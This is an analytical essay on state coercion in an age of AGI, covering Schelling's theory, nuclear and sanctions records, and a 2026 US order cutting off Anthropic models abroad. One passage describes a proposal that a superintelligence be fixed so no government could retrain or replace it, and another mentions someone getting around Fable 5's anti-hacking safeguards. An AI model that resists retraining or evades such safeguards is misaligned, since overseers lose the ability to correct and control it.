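Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Conquest is the first kind, so it doesn't require the victim to do anything. An army can seize a port, but it can make a parliament repeal a law only if its members fear something worse. A state can also combine conquest with deterrence by seizing territory and relying on its nuclear weapons to discourage resistance. The Arms Control Association's book review *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives Russia's intervention in Ukraine as an example.

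In ordinary bargaining, each side offers the other something it wants, and either can walk away. Blackmail is hard to distinguish from this when the threat is to stop supplying something, since Truman had no duty to feed the French army forever. One workable test is whether the supplier would have carried on if it had not wanted the concession. By this test, a government that stops deliveries to get a tax repealed is engaging in blackmail, but a company that stops them because the customer can't pay is not.

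A country that depends on another may change its policies even if nobody threatens it. A Portuguese minister might drop a plan to tax American AI because she worries about how Washington would react. This isn't blackmail if Washington has made no threat, although Portugal loses the tax either way. A state could also blackmail individual officials with private data about them, which requires surveillance rather than power over their country.

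### When a threat works

For blackmail to succeed, the blackmailer must be able to carry out the threat, and the target must believe that it will. The target must also trust that giving way will end the matter. Finally, giving way must cost less than the harm the target expects if it refuses. Schelling explains these conditions in words, but they fit into one inequality. The target should give way if

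C < (p − r) × H

where C is the cost of complying and H is the harm the blackmailer threatens. The target thinks it will suffer that harm with probability p if it refuses and with probability r even if it complies.

Suppose a demand would cost the target $10 billion. The table compares three threats, with costs in billions of dollars.

| Threat | H | p | r | (p − r) × H | Does the target give way? |
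|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off supplies | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16 | Yes |
| Cutting off supplies, by a state that often breaks its promises | 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | No |
| A devastating attack | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 5 | No |

The attack would do fifty times as much harm as the loss of supplies, but the target refuses because it sees only a 1 in 200 chance of an attack. Schelling compares such a threat to holding a large bomb and threatening to throw it unless somebody moves. Nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to comply.

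A blackmailer can cut off supplies at once, at little loss to itself, and restore them when the target complies. Schelling compares this to a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of dragging him out. The tenant suffers little on the first day, so he has no obvious moment to fight back, and the pressure grows until he leaves.

A very large threat can still work if the target thinks there is even a small chance of it happening. If the probability of the devastating attack rose from 0.5 to 2 percent, avoiding it would be worth $20 billion, and the target would give way. A state can try to raise the probability through brinkmanship, deliberately creating a situation that could get out of control, for example by putting its nuclear forces on alert. Much of the debate about nuclear blackmail concerns whether leaders are willing to do this.

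A target can protect itself by being able to hit back. China's nuclear weapons would lower p by making the United States less willing to attack. They would not make an attack any less terrible, because, as Schelling points out, hurting an enemy does not reduce one's own pain. The Netherlands could lower p a little by threatening to stop deliveries of chipmaking machines, but Portugal has few ways to lower it.

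The inequality leaves out some reasons for refusing. A government may fear that giving in will attract other blackmailers, or that voters will never forgive it. These fears add to C, and a blackmailer who underestimates them will demand too much.

### What the atomic monopoly brought the United States

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Japan surrendered under the threat of further atomic attacks, but the United States had already destroyed two of its cities, and Japan had other reasons to stop fighting. The United States gained much less from the Soviet Union through its monopoly.

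James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, expected the atomic bomb to make Soviet diplomats more cooperative. A colleague said he went to the September 1945 conference of foreign ministers in London with the "implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". According to *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes at one tense moment whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference achieved little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

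Historians disagree about how the bomb affected Soviet policy in the weeks before the London conference. Gill's *Cold War Origins* reviews Gar Alperovitz's argument that the bomb made American diplomacy firmer and the Soviet Union briefly more willing to yield. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin's policy hardened after Hiroshima, according to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Even on Alperovitz's account, the Soviet concessions had stopped by the London conference.

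Wolfers explained the failure in 1946, in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*. The main disputes were about issues like democracy in Eastern Europe, which most Americans considered secondary. The United States would not drop atomic bombs over them, and Soviet leaders knew it. In the inequality, H was enormous but p was close to zero. Wolfers thought the bomb might even have made diplomacy harder by arousing Soviet resentment. He also expected the Soviet Union to do everything it could to end the monopoly quickly, which it did.

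In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no nuclear weapons yet. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and the bomb may have helped to deter attacks on their aircraft. If it did, that was a success for deterrence rather than blackmail.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds, because the United States had only a handful of bombs in the first years. A state with AGI might be able to use its advantage every day, without destroying cities. This history shows only that a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not automatically bring political concessions.

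### Two hundred threats

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons generally make blackmail more effective. They used a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened military force. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. About 50 of the challengers had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

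The table gives success rates in percent. The adjusted figures account for other influences, such as conventional military strength and the importance of the issue.

| Comparison | With a nuclear advantage | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20 | 32 |
| Challenger has them and target does not | 16 | 33 |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, adjusted | 29 | 41 |
| Same, against targets without nuclear weapons, adjusted | 24 | 40 |

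The data give good reason to doubt that nuclear weapons make blackmail much easier. They do not prove that the weapons make it harder, because the adjusted difference between nuclear and other challengers is not statistically significant. Argentina refused nuclear-armed Britain's demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Iran kept its American hostages in 1979, although releasing them would have done little harm to its security.

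*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that a military threat works best if the challenger could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They would destroy a disputed city rather than capture it, and a state that used them for gain would face sanctions and new enemies.

Sechser and Fuhrmann find little sign that harder demands explain why nuclear states succeed less often. Only 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent for nonnuclear challengers. But one reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort the comparison.

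### The case for nuclear superiority

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reaches the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of war and the opponent is more likely to back down first. This could be true even if both sides would suffer terribly. He examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win.

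In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) also attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Some of their statistical results suggest that threats from states with weaker conventional forces succeed more often, which he considers absurd. He rejects the explanation that weak states make threats only when they have an unusually good chance of success, because Sechser and Fuhrmann report that such selection does not explain their results.

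A more serious problem with using Kroenig's evidence to study blackmail is that about 85 percent of the cases in the crisis database he uses contain no coercive threat, according to an analysis cited by Sechser and Fuhrmann. The database records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait. Superiority could help a state win crises in this broad sense without helping it to blackmail anyone. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the result depends heavily on the coding of cases and the choice of statistical model.

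Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report, reject both Kroenig's conclusion and this way of reasoning. They argue that nuclear crises depend so much on individual leaders, accidents and misjudgments that nobody should treat them as interchangeable data points. That objection also applies to Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics, but less strongly, because those cover many more threats, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

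### Only ten nuclear threats

A threat by a state with nuclear weapons is not necessarily a threat to use them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and also threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found only ten. Three plausibly succeeded:

- Japan surrendered in 1945 after the United States threatened more atomic attacks.
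- The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, though it won some concessions in return.
- China returned to border talks in 1969 after Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites.

With only ten cases, judging one differently changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and researchers do disagree about cases. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union hinted at a rocket attack unless they withdrew. They withdrew, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as two of their ten successes by nuclear states. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they think Britain and France very likely left for other reasons.

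Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to whether the target expected the threat. A government that enters a dispute with a nuclear state usually knows the risk, so those that stay in it tend to be determined, and the size of the other side's arsenal then does not predict who will give way. But an unexpected nuclear threat may change a government's mind, because the government had not taken that risk into account. In their list, two of the four threats that involved surprise succeeded, compared with one of the other six. These numbers are too small to prove the point, but the argument matters for AGI because a secret breakthrough could give a state abilities that no other government had planned for.

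### Economic sanctions

Sanctions are a better guide than nuclear weapons to threats that a state can carry out with little harm to itself. The Global Sanctions Data Base lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported that the database's researchers judged about half of the stated goals at least partly achieved and about 35 percent completely achieved. Political Capital (2022), a research institute in Budapest, cites a study in which the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell to about 30 percent. The institute adds that sanctions work better for modest goals than for changing a country's government.

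The 35 percent figure for sanctions and the 20 percent figure for threats by nuclear states measure different things. A military threat in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data fails if the challenger has to use force. The sanctions figure covers only sanctions that a government imposed, including those it threatened first, so it leaves out cases where the target gave in to the threat. The New York Times reports that the success rate is higher in another database that includes threats.

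It is also hard to know when to judge the result. McMaster, Lopez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sanctions as a Tool of Economic Statecraft* that many people considered the sanctions against apartheid South Africa a failure in the 1980s, but people later credited them with helping to free Nelson Mandela and bring democracy. A target can hold out for years if it has other suppliers or if its rulers do not suffer personally.

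### Governments that give way before anyone threatens them

All these records leave out cases in which a government expects a threat and gives way before it is made, so they may miss the most successful blackmail. Schelling notes that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although the Danes submitted because of the prospect of violence.

Hidden cases could change the results considerably. Suppose nuclear states made 50 recorded threats and 10 succeeded, a rate of 20 percent. If 20 other governments quietly gave way because they expected a threat, the real rate would be 30 out of 70, or 43 percent. The recorded rate could also be too high, because states may avoid making threats they expect to fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result hardly changed when they used a statistical model to estimate both when states make threats and when threats succeed, but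 such models cannot count unrecorded concessions.

Downes and Glaser doubt that fear of nuclear weapons has led many states to give in before a demand was made. The taboo against using these weapons is so strong that few governments would expect a nuclear threat over a small matter, and historians would notice a large concession. A target also has good reason to wait, because the demand may never come, and the target can usually still give in if it does.

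This reasoning is much less reassuring for threats to trade or supplies. Governments often restrict exports, so a customer can reasonably expect trouble even over a small matter. If Portugal never introduced its tax on AI, a historian might find no evidence except an old draft in a ministry. Waiting is riskier if a supplier can give more obedient customers better service without announcing a demand.

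### What AGI could change

AGI could strengthen a state's threats, for example by giving it new weapons or making other countries depend on it for AI. Stronger threats alone might not make blackmail much more successful. The United States could already threaten to destroy cities in 1945, but it was not believable that it would do so over Eastern Europe.

If a state could do serious harm without losing soldiers, breaking a taboo or attracting new enemies, its targets would have more reason to believe its threats. AGI might also meet Sechser and Fuhrmann's other condition, if it let a state seize what it wanted intact.

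A state that can carry out its threat in steps has a further advantage, because it can show that it is serious by doing mild harm first and keep most of the harm in reserve. Truman could have restored the French army's supplies in a day, but nobody can even partly undo a nuclear attack. Similarly, a state might slow another country's access to AI, or disable one computer network and leave the rest alone.

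AGI could also help a blackmailer choose its demands. Schelling emphasises that the blackmailer has to know what the target values and fears. With better information about its target, a state could estimate the most a government would give up and ask for slightly less.

It is much less clear whether AGI would make promises more believable. In principle, a blackmailer could hand control of the supply to an automated system that both sides could inspect, and that would continue the supply as long as the target complied. But the blackmailer would still own the computers and could replace the system. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would find it hardest to make believable promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. Its target might refuse even a small demand if it expected a larger one the next year.

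## Withholding AI as a threat

A threat to withhold AI is much easier to believe than a threat of war, because the state making it would lose no soldiers by carrying it out. How much the threat can achieve depends on how badly the other country needs the AI and how quickly it could find a replacement.

### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman examined this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides usually gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it, but one may suffer more. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while less than 2 percent of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. Germany could have bought tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgaria would have had to find new customers for most of its exports.

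Hirschman argued that a country has more influence over a trading partner if the partner gains a lot from the trade and would face a long and painful adjustment without it. Influence also comes from people in the partner country whose income depends on the trade and who want their government to protect it. For example, the owner of a Lisbon software company built on an American model might lobby against a tax on American AI before the US government had said anything about it.

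In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman apply similar reasoning to networks. Payments and data often travel between countries through a few central hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can spy on what passes through it or shut other countries out of the network, even if it trades little with them. Banks arrange international payments using the messaging system of SWIFT, a Belgian company. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks.

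An AI company that serves the world from American data centres is also a hub. Its customers send every request to its computers, and they can't stockpile answers as they could stockpile gas. But a firm can sometimes switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, which is much faster than building a second pipeline. The United States therefore has much less leverage if China offers a comparable model, and hardly any over a firm that runs a good enough open-weight model on its own computers.

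### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the public. The organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic then released a newer model, Mythos 5, to vetted partners and the same model with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to everyone.

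On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The government said it acted because somebody had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping hackers, though Anthropic considered the problem minor.

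The order had two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, as it had previously done to block sales of advanced chips to China.

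Both grounds were open to challenge. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. But these doubts did little to help users abroad, because a lawsuit takes much longer than switching off a model.

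The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The restrictions on OpenAI's model ended later.

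The government kept the power it had used. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to an Axios report reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

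### What allies lost and how they reacted

Most users abroad lost little, because they were without one company's newest models for 18 days and could use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the meantime. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*).

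The loss was more serious for people who protect computer networks, since a slightly weaker model may miss the flaw that an attacker finds. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked this access days later. The order also shut out foreign safety institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

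Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance", so Britain, one of America's closest allies, was treated the same as China. In a New York Post report reprinted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), an American official said that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical".

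Politicians across Europe called for more AI of their own. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanded Fable 5 back and called for Dutch models.

Governments then acted less defiantly. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI, while the order was still in force or just ending. France had at first opposed joining. The cut-off did not stop the EU from joining, though it had its own reasons to do so, since the group offers some protection against Chinese pressure.

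The United States suffered some of the damage itself. Companies that pay for AI need reliable access to it, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said customers would now expect similar trouble with future models from OpenAI and Google (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to shift somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

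### Why the June order was not blackmail

Blackmail requires a demand, and the United States did not ask any foreign state for anything. Its demand was that Anthropic pause the release, and officials sent the letter when the company refused, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. If Washington had wanted to blackmail Britain, Starmer's request would have been a convenient time to demand something in return. Instead, officials indicated that they would probably lift the controls for everybody or for nobody, and they followed that approach for Fable 5.

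The case is therefore strong evidence that the United States can cut off foreign users, but weak evidence that it would do so to extract concessions. It still made a future threat easier to believe. Before June, foreign governments might have doubted that the United States would interrupt one of its most successful exports. They now know that it can happen without warning and for reasons unrelated to their countries.

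The order was also poorly targeted, because Americans lost the models too. A government that wanted to put pressure on one country would prefer to spare its own citizens. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls that check the nationality of AI users, including those who reach a model indirectly through other software. If AI companies and their customers build such controls, the next order could cut off only foreigners, or only the citizens of one country, such as Portugal.

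A later dispute came closer to blackmail. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter addressed to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the draft said they could not combine membership in Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both groups, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*.

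Unlike the June order, this letter would have made a demand of foreign governments. But Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it, and the penalty would have been exclusion from a group rather than the loss of AI models. The American statement also commits its signatories to "pro-growth, pro-innovation" regulation, which some governments may read as a request to relax their AI laws. A spokesman for the European Commission said in July that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

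### Venezuela in 2019 and Ukraine in 2025

In October 2019 the American software company Adobe announced that it would close all its accounts in Venezuela, because President Trump had banned most dealings with the Venezuelan government. Designers and photographers had three weeks to save their files. Adobe then obtained a licence from the US government and kept most of its services running. As in June 2026, a broad order led a company to cut off many people the order was not aimed at. The wider sanctions were meant to force Venezuela's president from power, but nobody expected the loss of Adobe's software to make him resign.

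The United States used digital services as pressure more directly in March 2025, after a public quarrel between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It stopped sharing military intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts in a government programme that supplied commercial satellite images. American officials linked the pause to Ukraine's willingness to negotiate with Russia. About a week later, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed sharing intelligence.

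This was compellence, and it appears to have worked. But the United States had also stopped delivering weapons, so nobody can tell how much withholding intelligence contributed. The demand was fairly modest, since Ukraine had to accept a ceasefire only if Russia did too. Ukraine was also at war and could not replace American intelligence within days. A country at peace that lost its AI would usually have more time and better substitutes.

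### What a cut-off would cost

The yearly cost of a cut-off depends on how much of the economy relies on the best AI, how large the frontier premium is, and how much of that gap other substitutes can make up:

loss = output × share that relies on frontier AI × frontier premium × (1 − share recovered)

The other substitutes might be a rival company's frontier model, an older model that the supplier still offers, or skilled people. The table uses invented percentages for a hypothetical country with an output of $300 billion a year, somewhat less than Portugal's. The premium is the part of AI-reliant output that would disappear if firms had only open or cheap models.

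| | Relies on frontier AI | Frontier premium | Recovered | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, one company's best models cut off | 5% | 10% | 80% | $0.3 billion |
| Heavy use, all American AI cut off | 60% | 20% | 25% | $27 billion |
| The same, with very good open models | 60% | 3% | 25% | $4 billion |

The first row resembles June 2026, and over 18 days the loss would be about $15 million. In the second row the country loses 9 percent of its output, as much as in a severe depression. Suppose the leading state demanded something that would cost the country $10 billion, and the government put the chance of a cut-off at 90 percent if it refused and 10 percent if it complied. Complying would reduce its expected loss from a cut-off by $21.6 billion in the second row and about $3 billion in the third. It should therefore comply in the second case and refuse in the third, although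 its economy uses just as much AI in both.

Having several American suppliers protects a firm well against losing one of them. In June a firm in Lisbon could replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all subject to American law, so a firm that uses all three is no safer from a general order than a firm that uses one. This shared exposure is the main way single-state control adds to the danger. If China had an equally good AI, the share recovered could rise from 25 percent to nearly 100 percent.

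The formula assumes firms have already switched to an alternative. If those that relied on AI lost half their output for a month while they rebuilt and tested their software, the country would lose $7.5 billion in that month, almost twice the yearly loss in the third row. A short cut-off can therefore do a lot of harm even where the alternatives are excellent, unless firms have practised using them. The formula also leaves out harm that does not appear in output, such as a power grid with weaker protection against hackers.

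The supplier's loss would probably be much smaller. If the country paid American companies $10 billion a year and half of that was profit, the companies would lose $5 billion a year, or less if computing power was scarce enough that they could sell the spare capacity to others. As with Germany and Bulgaria, the supplier could easily give up a trade that its customer could not do without. The leading state would lose more from customers in other countries, who might look for suppliers outside its control before it cut them off too.

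### What other countries could withhold in return

The United States also depends on other countries for AI hardware. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply it with chipmaking machines, optics, wafers and the fast memory that AI processors use, and Taiwan makes the most advanced processors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such chokepoints are useful in almost every future and most valuable when AI is most dangerous to middle powers.

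The two sides' threats would take effect at different speeds, though. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, existing American data centres would run as before, and a chip shortage would grow over months and years. If the United States withdrew its AI, Dutch firms would suffer the same day. The Netherlands could therefore give way in the first week even if it would have won a longer contest. Its chokepoint did not prevent the June cut-off, in which Dutch users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, but nobody had threatened to use the chokepoint, so June was not a real test of it.

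Forethought's plan for middle powers, which it published before the June order, relies on such threats. It starts from the observation that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. They should support it, and insist in return that their companies get frontier AI on the same terms as American ones and that their armed forces get comparable access. To make a refusal costly, Forethought suggests several measures:

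- building secure data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access
- using so much AI that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off
- buying large stakes in the companies
- threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses access.

The first three mainly give AI companies a reason to oppose a cut-off. That offers some protection, but in June Anthropic opposed the order and still had to obey it. A data centre in Portugal would also give the Portuguese government little leverage if an American company controlled the software, because the company could switch off the model from California. The government could seize the building, but it might get only chips that it couldn't easily maintain or replace.

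An ally's threat to turn to China is aimed at the US government. Forethought admits that few politicians would consider it today. It would also be hard to carry out, because American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so a Dutch company that sold such equipment to China could face American penalties. And if China's AI is much worse than America's, the ally would have given up its alliance for an inferior product. The threat is most believable when China is close behind, which is also when the United States is furthest from a monopoly.

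Forethought expects this leverage to decline as the United States pulls ahead, so it adds a second stage in which middle powers would use their remaining influence to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States crush them. Threats to destroy data centres could help enforce such a deal. In the favourable case, the United States would give up little, since it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the promise would be binding only if no American government could retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently giving machines a great deal of political and military power. Other countries would find it very difficult to verify that this had been done.

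Brookings takes nearly the opposite view of chokepoints. It thinks middle powers should not use them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Washington could respond by putting conditions on chips and cloud services or by using its security relationships. Brookings would rather make mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since dependence restrains the United States only if it suspects the other side might act on it. An open threat strengthens that suspicion but also makes it harder for an American president to back down.

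Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for Europe to build its own technology, has a more basic objection, which is that she regards this kind of leverage as vassalage. An ally that hosts American data centres, supplies American chipmakers and supports American foreign policy in return for access to AI resembles a vassal who serves a lord in return for protection, especially if only the United States can end the arrangement without ruin. The comparison fits less well if the leading state can't replace what the ally supplies. South Korea's memory chips give it some ability to enforce a bargain, while Portugal would depend almost entirely on the leading state's good faith.

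### An allied model for $500 billion

The surest protection against losing access to foreign AI is to own an equally good model. In his interview with Reed, recorded a week after the June order, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for roughly $500 billion over four years. He estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The group might include Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The yearly cost would be less than half a percent of their combined output.

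Leicht nevertheless expects that it won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers. The project would also need around three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. The United States could also deny the project access to American coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at leading laboratories. The project's engineers would then fall further behind as their competitors' agents improved. The United States could also retaliate in unrelated areas, by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence about Ukraine.

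So a project meant to end dependence on the United States would depend on it for years. Leicht finds it unrealistic to expect a government that considered Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners to sell them the chips to build their own version. The budget might also be too small. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. An allied laboratory could save money by copying methods that others had discovered, but it would then probably stay some months behind.

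Leicht still thinks every other strategy is a bet. A country without its own frontier model has to hope that open models stay close behind, that the United States remains reasonable, or that most of the profit from AI goes to the firms that use it. He prefers that countries make several of these bets at once, and recommends that allies specialise in things that abundant AI would make more valuable, such as advanced manufacturing. If an AI invented a medicine, for example, somebody would still have to test it and a factory would still have to produce it.

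### Whether using more AI weakens a country

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and the American policy expert Dean Ball also argue that middle powers should stop trying to win the race to build AI. They think these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ball later fiercely criticized the June order, calling it "cartoonish".

The disadvantage of fast adoption is that it increases the harm a cut-off would do, because it raises the share of output that relies on frontier AI, which is a term in the cost formula. According to Brookings, this dependence grows as data builds up inside the supplier's systems, workers learn skills that fit only one product, and governments become reluctant to disturb services that people use every day. Firms that have dismissed the people who used to do the work can't simply go back to doing it without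 AI.

The country would also have less to offer. In an ordinary quarrel, Portugal can threaten to withhold its workers' products, and the United States would have to make them itself or buy them elsewhere. If AGI can produce many of them more cheaply, that threat loses its value just as the American threat becomes more serious. Leicht points out that the United States would also have an incentive to rebuild its own industry so that it no longer relied on allies' factories. In the introduction to the interview, Reed imagines that the dominant power then wants a country's land, a military base or a natural resource. A government with no economic leverage could do very little to resist.

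This argument is persuasive for a country that has a single source of AI and few goods that others need, but it does not follow that such a country should avoid AI. If Portugal refused to use AI, it would be safe from a cut-off, but its exporters would lose customers to automated competitors, and as it became poorer it would have less to bargain with. Adopting AI can also give a country goods worth withholding. If Portuguese factories used AI to make a component that American companies could not easily get elsewhere, the two countries would depend more on each other.

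Bargaining power depends on which side would suffer more from a break, as Hirschman argued about trade. Leicht and Ball take this into account. In the version of their paper published by FAI, one question they want middle powers to answer is what contractual, technical and institutional arrangements would secure their access. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not fulfil contracts that its government had forbidden.

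### Keeping alternatives

Brookings recommends that middle powers aim for enough independence to keep a choice, without trying to make everything themselves. They could stockpile advanced chips and require that public bodies be able to move their data and software between suppliers. Open-weight models could serve as a fallback when governments restrict the best systems. These measures would reduce the losses during and after a switch, though they would not close the gap with the frontier.

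Governments can help create alternatives with money they already spend. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the public funding planned for Europe's AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, is at most €10 billion. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their purchases to one another's suppliers, starting with hospitals, power grids and other systems where control matters more than price. It sees the best opportunity in robotics and industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant, though China is already strong.

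Even then, some dependence would remain. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still interfere with its hardware supply. But relying on chips has an important advantage over relying on a rented model, because the chips already installed in Japan would normally keep working even if Washington blocked further deliveries.

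Building alternatives also takes time. Noetra aims to have its first major model around the 2028 financial year, and Europe's first gigafactories will probably not open until about the middle of that year. Practising a switch to an existing open-weight model is much quicker. A tax office or hospital could run its work on one for a day, see what fails, and fix it before any foreign government makes a threat.

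## Military and cyber threats

A state with AGI could threaten to attack other countries as well as to cut off their AI. Threats of nuclear attack have seldom won concessions, largely because targets doubted that anyone would carry them out. A threat would be much easier to believe if the state making it could defeat its enemy with little harm to itself, and some people expect AGI to make that possible.

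### The Gulf War comparison

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument that AI could bring military dominance. He compares a lead in superintelligence with the American lead in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq, but its guided bombs, stealth aircraft and sensors put it 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

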